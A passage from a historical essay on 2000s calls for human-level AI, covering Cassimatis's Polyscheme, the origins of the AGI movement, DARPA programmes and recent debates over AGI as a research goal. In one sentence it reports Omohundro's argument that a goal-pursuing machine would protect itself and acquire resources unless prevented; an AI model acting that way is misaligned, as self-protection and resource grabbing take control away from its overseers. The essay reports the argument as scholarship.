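1. The system focuses on "the ladder will stay in place". Every specialist evaluates this by its own method and translates the result into a common language.
2. The results leave the question open, so the system simulates a world in which the robot climbs. In this world, the specialist for physics infers that the bottom slides.
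3. The system sets a subgoal of finding out whether someone can hold the ladder and focuses on that. The vision specialist, which has access to a camera, detects a person.
4. Identity matching links this person to somebody who held the ladder the day before, so the system can use what it stored about them.

An algorithm in Polyscheme is therefore a sequence of propositions to focus on. The system can interleave two such sequences, and what it finds partway through one is immediately available to the other. Cassimatis and colleagues used this on a robot so that new information from the camera could affect every step of its planning. However, the specialists can share only what can be expressed as propositions, and the exact way a ladder wobbles is much harder to express like this than the fact that the ladder is against the wall.

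### Parsing a sentence as a series of events

To show that one substrate could serve very different subjects, Cassimatis took a Polyscheme model of how infants reason about objects and used it to work out the grammar of sentences. Cassimatis (2004), in *Grammatical Processing Using the Mechanisms of Physical Inference*, treated each spoken word as an event and matched grammar to physics:

| In a sentence | In the physical world |
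|---|---|
| Word or phrase | Event |
| Word order | Order in time |
| Phrase inside a larger phrase | Part of a larger event |
| What "it" refers to | Whether two sightings are of one object |
| Subject or object that nobody says aloud | Object hidden behind a screen |

One example was the sentence "The dog John bought bit him." When the model receives "dog", it infers that a "determiner" event should have come just before, and identifies this event with "the". "Bought" implies that somebody bought something, but no object follows the verb. The model infers a missing object, much as an infant can infer a hidden obstacle when a ball rolls behind a screen and doesn't come out. It identifies both this object and the subject of "bit" with "the dog".

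A mechanism Polyscheme already used for objects also helps explain a rule that many linguists considered specific to language. Once Polyscheme has recognised a whole object, the mechanism reduces attention to its parts, because they usually move with it. In "The doctor Mary met at Bill's house likes herself", "herself" has to mean the doctor, not Mary. "Mary" is part of the phrase "the doctor Mary met at Bill's house", so the same mechanism makes "Mary" a less likely match for "herself".

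The model needed no new kinds of representation for grammar, though Cassimatis had to add grammatical knowledge to the existing specialists. His work shows that they could be reused for several constructions that linguists find difficult. He reported worked examples but no accuracy figures on a standard test, so it is unclear how well the parser would do on ordinary text. Charniak's statistical parser had already scored about 90% on newspaper sentences in 2000. Cassimatis wrote that considerable work remained, including more languages and more kinds of grammar.

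The notation's generality could also explain the match. Events, parts, times and identities can describe almost anything with a structure, including a recipe or a tax return, so using them to describe grammar is weak evidence that people use the same mechanisms for grammar and physics. The example with "herself" is better evidence because a specific physical mechanism produced a specific grammatical result.

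Even basic problems of the substrate, such as reasoning about time, were difficult. In *Human-Level Natural Language Understanding* (2013), a thesis that Cassimatis supervised, Perrin Bignoli explained that a standard reasoning program needs a separate copy of each changeable fact for every moment. Intervals are more compact, but 100 moments allow about 5,000 intervals, so Bignoli's system created them only as needed. The thesis also compared SkyPhrase, a language system from this line of work, with Siri, Google and Wolfram|Alpha on questions about restaurants. SkyPhrase was closer to the football program of 2006 than to a mechanism for all of thought.

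### Other routes in 2004 and 2006

The Arlington symposium and the special issue brought together quite different ideas of integration. dblp's *AAAI Fall Symposium 2004* (2004) lists fourteen symposium papers. Of the seven articles in AI Magazine's *Vol. 27 No. 2* (2006), five developed work from those papers, and the other two were by Cassimatis and Langley.

Langley's advice was nearly the opposite of Minsky's, which was to keep adding parts. Langley wanted researchers to commit to one architecture with fixed kinds of memory and fixed ways of using them, so that the parts constrain each other. He illustrated this with his own architecture, ICARUS, and the task of driving in a city.

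In *Engines of the Brain*, Granger (2006) looked for the parts in brain anatomy. He hypothesised that brain circuits carry out a basic "instruction set" from which all other mental operations are built. In a 2005 draft of the article, he described one such circuit, a loop between the cortex and the thalamus. In simulations, the circuit's first response places an object in a broad category, such as flowers. Feedback then suppresses the part of the input that produced this response, and the remainder produces a second, finer one, such as thin flowers. Granger could thus derive an algorithm without deciding beforehand what it should do, but an algorithm that sorts flowers is still far from one that can explain why a ladder is unsafe.

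Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski, whose paper was at Arlington but not in the special issue, proposed building machines that excel at all established, validated tests of intelligence. Together, these tests demand so many abilities that a builder would have to combine them. They took the idea from a 1973 paper by Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, and demonstrated it with a robot called PERI. They expected to build such machines almost entirely with logic, so their plan combined abilities without combining many methods.

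Learning played a small part in this work. In a message that Goertzel quoted, an attendee who signed as Bill, probably the symposium author Bill Hibbard, complained that most of the systems at Arlington "made logical reasoning fundamental with learning as an add-on".

### What learning achieved

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the general case against such designs in "The Bitter Lesson" (2019). He argued that building in human knowledge helps at first, but that search and learning eventually work better because they are general methods that can use ever more computing power. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He advised researchers to stop building in simple ways of thinking about space, objects and other agents. These and similar ways of thinking make up most of Cassimatis's substrate.

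Language models support Sutton's view on common sense. Kassan's sentence about the parade permit is the type of puzzle that researchers later made into a standard test, the Winograd Schema Challenge. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2023) recounted that language models with extra training on similar puzzles had passed 90% by 2019. Nobody had given them Cyc's facts or a theory of fear and permits. Language models also learn from far more text than the chatbots Minsky criticised, which had thousands of conversations. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

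DeepSeek's next step is relevant to Minsky's critics because it improved a model's reasoning without anyone writing a catalogue of failures and remedies. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its researchers took V3 and rewarded it mainly for correct final answers. During training, the model's score on a mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71%, and it increasingly went back over its reasoning and tried other approaches. Liu and colleagues found in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that V3 already showed some of this behaviour before the extra training, so the model had probably picked it up from text.

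Defenders of integration can answer that many of the strongest systems still combine methods. Forbus, who was at St. Thomas and wrote for the special issue, later described integrated intelligence as a revolution still to come, after those in deep learning, knowledge graphs and reasoning. A more recent example of integration is *AlphaEvolve* (2025), in which Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind had language models propose changes to computer programs, ran the programs to score them and kept the best for further changes. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969. This approach is close to genetic programming, one of the baby machines Minsky dismissed, except that the changes come from a model that already contains a lot of programming knowledge.

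Proof checkers are an even better example for Minsky's side. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, wrote up a proof by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system from Harmonic that writes proofs for the checker Lean. A neural network is good at suggesting promising steps, and Lean rejects the proof if any step is wrong. Minsky's matrix divides the work in the same way, with statistics for problems with many weak clues and logic for those where one error changes the whole result.

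But combinations of methods also get replaced. In 2024, Google DeepMind reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad with two systems that relied on formal proof, after people translated the problems into formal language. A year later, its Gemini model reached gold-medal level by reading the problems and writing the proofs in ordinary language.

Sutton's argument allows some combinations, since search was one of his two methods. Language models only partly support his argument. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he noted that they also take in much human knowledge, because people wrote the text they learn from, and he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

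The disagreement is over who decides what the parts are and when to use them. Minsky wanted researchers to write down much of that knowledge, and Cassimatis wanted them to design a common set of operations. In most current AI agents, developers choose the available tools, but a language model decides when to search the Web, run a program or call a proof checker, which it learned to do in training. This is closer to Nilsson's 1995 prediction of a general program that uses specialised ones as tools than to Minsky's or Cassimatis's architecture.

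## How was the call tied to the AGI movement, and what became of it?

While advocates of the call were holding their meetings, Ben Goertzel and others were organising under a different name, artificial general intelligence (AGI). The AGI group also wanted broadly capable machines, and several of its members took part in the advocates' events. But the group had begun its main project, a book, before most of those events.

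### How the AGI movement formed

Goertzel edited the book with Cassio Pennachin, a colleague at the software company Novamente. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, helped build the movement and still updates an online introduction to it. According to Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, the editors started work in 2001, and the contributors wrote most of the chapters in 2002 and 2003.

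The provisional title was "Real AI", but Goertzel recalled in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he rejected it as too controversial. Around 2002 he asked friends for something better, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it but liked the alternatives less. Some years later he learned that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had already used the phrase.

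According to Springer's page, Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* came out in hardback on 30 November 2006 with a 2007 copyright date, although references to the book give various years. The group had already met that May, at a workshop of about forty researchers in Bethesda, Maryland. The University of Memphis hosted the first full conference, AGI-08, on 1–3 March 2008, and the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* followed in 2009.

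### Who belonged to both circles?

The call is very unlikely to have produced the AGI movement, since most of the book existed before the Arlington symposium of October 2004. Minsky's older complaints may have encouraged the editors. The book's description opens with a 2000 interview in which he said that AI had only "collections of dumb specialists in small domains". But Goertzel had been trying to build a general system at Webmind before the interview, so he probably quoted Minsky for support rather than getting the idea from him.

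The links between people are easier to document:

| | With the callers | With the AGI movement |
|---|---|---|
| Cassimatis | Co-chair at Arlington, co-editor of the 2006 special issue | Programme committee and paper, AGI-08; chapter in a 2012 volume |
| Goertzel, Pennachin and Moshe Looks | Joint paper at Arlington | Book (Goertzel and Pennachin); papers at AGI-08 |
| Wang | Paper at Arlington | Co-editor of the AGI-08 proceedings |
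| Bill Hibbard | Paper at Arlington | Papers at AGI-08 |
| Selmer Bringsjord | Paper at Arlington | Paper at AGI-08; chapter in the 2012 volume |
| Sloman | Joint paper and St. Thomas, 2002 | Programme committee, AGI-08 |
| Lenat | St. Thomas, 2002 | Programme committee, AGI-08 |

The Arlington symposium thus let Goertzel's group present its ideas within AAAI more than a year before the group held its own workshop. The group later used the call to justify a conference, AGI-08. In the announcement Goertzel circulated in 2007, the organisers wrote that more and more researchers saw the need for "returning to the original goals of the field".

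Sloman and Lenat were on the conference committee, but this is weak evidence that they were involved, because researchers often lend their names to a new conference. Neither seems to have refereed papers for it. Cassimatis did, and he also presented a paper on using a cognitive substrate to understand language. Of the main researchers who made the call, only he clearly worked in the AGI movement too.

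In a June 2007 version of his introduction, Wang wrote that calls for general-purpose systems had returned within mainstream AI since 2004, and that books with similar aims had appeared outside it "more or less coincidentally". He thought these two trends had begun to meet at recent events, but he did not describe the AGI movement as an offshoot of the call. He also listed Cassimatis's Polyscheme and Lenat's Cyc as AGI projects, though both were older than the movement.

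### Where the callers' ideas had an influence

Nilsson's influence on the AGI movement is the clearest. In October 2009 a group of AGI researchers met at the University of Tennessee to draw up a roadmap for the field. Adams, Arel and colleagues published the results in *AI Magazine* as *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012). They had no well-defined starting point or agreed destination, and they thought a detailed measure of general intelligence was practically impossible, so they adopted a "pragmatic" goal, the educable system, which they quoted from Nilsson's 2005 essay.

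Their first requirement was that the system should take on new tasks without being reprogrammed, which was also the point of Nilsson's office robot. But they measured progress against a child's development rather than by jobs. They drew a map with the stages of that development along one side and the child's growing use of other people's help and tools along the other, and placed seven test scenarios on it. The group also drew on two workshops about measuring human-level AI that John Laird, of the University of Michigan, and Pat Langley organised in 2008 and 2009.

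A year later Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, listed four possible definitions of AGI, from what he considered the easiest to the hardest: passing for human in a half-hour conversation, making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, earning a university degree, and passing Nilsson's employment test.

Cassimatis's later work for the movement was more critical of existing research than his substrate papers had been. In his chapter in Wang and Goertzel's *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), he argued that a cognitive scientist could do excellent work by the field's own standards without making progress on human-level intelligence. For example, a linguist can use a theory to predict which sentences people find grammatical. The theory may do this by generating huge numbers of sentence structures and then ruling most of them out, and nobody expects it to explain how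 a listener understands a sentence within a second or two.

One of Cassimatis's examples is close to McCarthy's problem of unforeseen facts. A hill symbol on a map means there is a hill, unless a developer has since levelled it or the map shows shifting sand dunes. But the symbol is reliable after all if the dunes are part of a protected historical site or the map uses fresh satellite images. People recognise such exceptions almost at once, although nobody could have taught them the whole list. Cassimatis proposed a new subfield, "intelligence science", to study how they do it, but the name does not seem to have caught on.

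### How the two groups differed

McCarthy, Minsky, Nilsson and Winston had all been presidents of AAAI, so they could complain about the field from within. Goertzel had left university posts in the 1990s and ran small software companies. According to Wang, the AGI researchers set up their own conferences because mainstream AI did not widely accept their view. But they weren't complete outsiders. Klein (2007), another organiser, advertised AGI-08 in *CFP* as held "in cooperation with AAAI", and the conference's programme committee included researchers from IBM and Carnegie Mellon University.

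Goertzel and Pennachin also expected results sooner than McCarthy did. In their preface they wrote that AGI work was "explicitly focused on engineering general intelligence in the short term", whereas McCarthy had asked funders for patience.

"Human-level AI" defines the goal by comparison with people. "AGI" comes from the psychologists' idea of general intelligence, the factor they use to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The name sets no upper limit, which left room for projects that made little attempt to imitate people. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, for example, is a mathematical definition of an agent that would choose the best actions in a very wide range of environments. No computer can run it exactly, but researchers can try to approximate it.

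AGI researchers were also more open about wanting to go beyond human abilities. In his 2014 survey for the movement's journal, *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel described the goal as general intelligence "comparable to, and ultimately perhaps greater than, that of human beings". The main statements of the call, from 2005 and 2006, focused on reaching the human level. This was partly a difference of emphasis, since Minsky had argued in *Scientific American* in 1994 that robots would eventually inherit the earth.

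The groups differed most in how much attention they gave to danger. None of the fourteen papers that dblp lists for Arlington has a title about risk. The 2006 AGI workshop ended with panel discussions, including one on how to ensure "responsible AGI". A workshop attached to AGI-08 included Steve Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives", which argued that a machine pursuing almost any goal would have reason to protect itself and acquire resources unless its designers prevented this. But few AGI researchers concluded they should slow down. Wang reports that most expect their work to benefit humanity, and he thinks faster research is the way to solve the remaining safety problems.

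### What the call achieved inside mainstream AI

DARPA provided the largest sums. Its Personalized Assistant that Learns programme began in 2003, while Brachman ran the DARPA office in charge of it. The programme paid the research institute SRI International and many partners to build CALO, a software assistant for office workers. CALO had to combine learning, reasoning and language, much as Brachman wanted. The project ended in 2008. Its best-known result was the product Siri, which SRI spun off as a company and Apple bought in 2010.

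A smaller DARPA programme, Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA), came closer to the aim of the call. Winston and Howard Shrobe led MIT's part. In *CHIP*, Shrobe, Tennenbaum and colleagues (September 2006) described an architecture meant to cover the full range of human cognition. They started from a story in which George is looking for his pen. He checks the kitchen table and the living room, notices something shiny in a cup, hears a noise, turns and sees the cat running away, then empties the cup and finds the pen.

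The design divides the work behind such behaviour into perception, control and action, and also into reactive, deliberative and reflective levels, much like Sloman's three layers. George turns towards the noise without thinking, through a reactive loop from perception to action. If he decided that it was only the cat and ignored it, he would be using the deliberative level. Signals also run downwards. A quick first impression that a room is an office leads the system to expect a bookcase against the wall, and this expectation directs the eyes and makes a bookcase easier to recognise.

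Shrobe and colleagues put learning into every part of their design, which would have answered the complaint that most systems at Arlington treated learning as an add-on. But they had only a plan and some experiments with components, and DARPA cancelled the phase in which teams would have built their designs. The name BICA survived because Alexei Samsonovich, who co-wrote the AGI roadmap, helped turn the program into a series of annual conferences.

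AAAI's main conference in 2007 had a special track on "integrated intelligence", chaired by Langley and Reid Simmons of Carnegie Mellon. They asked for tested methods that combined abilities from different areas of AI, and AAAI accepted anything from a link between two components to a complete robot. The track kept the call's method of combining abilities but not its goal of human-level AI, so researchers could take part without any interest in that goal. This made the track easier to fit into a large conference, and AAAI ran similar ones in some later years.

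Beal and Winston kept the goal of human-level intelligence in their 2009 special issue, describing it as human-like breadth, flexibility and resilience. The issue was a one-off publication and did not create a lasting programme.

Langley made the most durable attempt. In 2011 he organised an AAAI symposium on "cognitive systems", which 76 people registered for. As a participant recounted in EIS Blog's *Report on the AAAI Fall Symposium on Advances in Cognitive Systems*, Langley blamed the field's narrowness on four things:

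- faster computers, which let "dumb methods" solve limited problems
- numerical scores, which favoured small improvements on familiar tasks
- "theorem envy"
- commercial success on narrow problems

Langley wanted more exploratory work on complete systems, and from 2012 the meetings continued as a conference series with its own journal, *Advances in Cognitive Systems*. It was still unclear how to judge such systems. The participant thought standard problem sets were no longer enough, but planned to evaluate his own *StarCraft*-playing program by having it play the computer game against people. This was a sensible test of how well it played *StarCraft*, but it could not show whether the program was good at anything else.

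These efforts gave interested researchers places to publish and meet. They did not change what most of the field worked on, and in 2011 Langley was still making much the same complaint that Brachman had made in 2005.

### Should AGI be the goal of AI research?

The goal returned to the centre of AI mainly through companies. Goertzel's circle has a direct personal link to DeepMind, one of the leading laboratories, through Legg, who suggested the name AGI and co-founded the company in 2010. The link to Nilsson is much weaker. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which resembles the employment test, but no known document shows that OpenAI took the definition from Nilsson, and paid work is an obvious yardstick.

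AAAI returned to the question in March 2025 with a report on the future of AI research that included a chapter on AGI. The association's outgoing president, Francesca Rossi, led the work, which covered 17 topics (AIhub, *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research*, 2025). The panel of 24 researchers also surveyed 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics (The Decoder). Of the respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI (TechSpot), and 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly.

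The respondents answered the question about scaling before most of the systems described in earlier sections existed, so their answer is a poor guide to how far AI has come since. Later progress does not simply prove them wrong, because developers also changed their training methods. The answer about priorities depends less on forecasts, since a researcher can believe that AGI is close and still think it a bad goal.

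Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues made the fullest case against the goal in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). They argued that the shared name creates an illusion of agreement. "General" can mean, among other things, that a system already performs many tasks, that people can train it for any task, or that it copes with data unlike its training data. A laboratory can make progress on one of these and announce it as progress on another. Vague goals also make bad science easier, because almost any result can count as support.

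They also objected to how researchers choose the goal. Deciding which abilities count as intelligent involves social and ethical values, even if a definition looks purely technical. Commercial incentives can also make a goal popular without good scientific or social reasons. They gave OpenAI's economic definition of AGI as an example. They recommended pursuing several specific goals, using a variety of methods, and involving a wider range of people in choosing among them.

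Their point about vagueness applies less to Nilsson, who said plainly what kind of system he wanted. It applies well to the AGI movement, which by Wang's account still has no common objective or technology. Adams and colleagues had given the main reason for keeping a single goal, which is that the task is so large that research groups must coordinate, and they need a shared goal to do so. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accepted that a unifying goal might be useful and suggested "supporting and benefiting human beings". This is a better statement of what AI is for, but it is at least as vague as AGI and would help researchers even less in choosing what to build.

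In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026), Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued that machines had already reached that level. They proposed judging machines as people judge one another, by accumulating evidence rather than by a single decisive test. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes three levels of evidence. The lowest is adequate conversation and basic literacy. The second is gold-medal results in olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. Chen and colleagues held that the best language models had reached the lower two levels, and that general intelligence does not require the third.

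One objection to comparing people and language models only by their outputs is that engineers designed the models and know the principle by which they work. This seems weak, because knowing that a network learned by predicting words does not tell anyone what it can do afterwards. Davis's point about vocational exams is more damaging because it applies equally to olympiads and doctoral problems. On all of these tests, a high score is weaker evidence of general intelligence in a machine than in a person.

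*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply on a philosophy blog, raises a different problem, which is that Chen and colleagues moved from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same. A reader can accept that current models have some general intelligence without accepting that they have reached the goal companies are pursuing, such as outperforming people at most paid work.

Wang also rejected such announcements. In an update to his introduction that same month, he called claims that AGI has been achieved "only personal opinions", because researchers have no agreed way to measure it. He added that people often credit a system with an ability after seeing one instance of it, even though the system may fail in many other cases. He complained that the public now takes "AGI" to mean large language models and is mostly unaware of other approaches, including his own.
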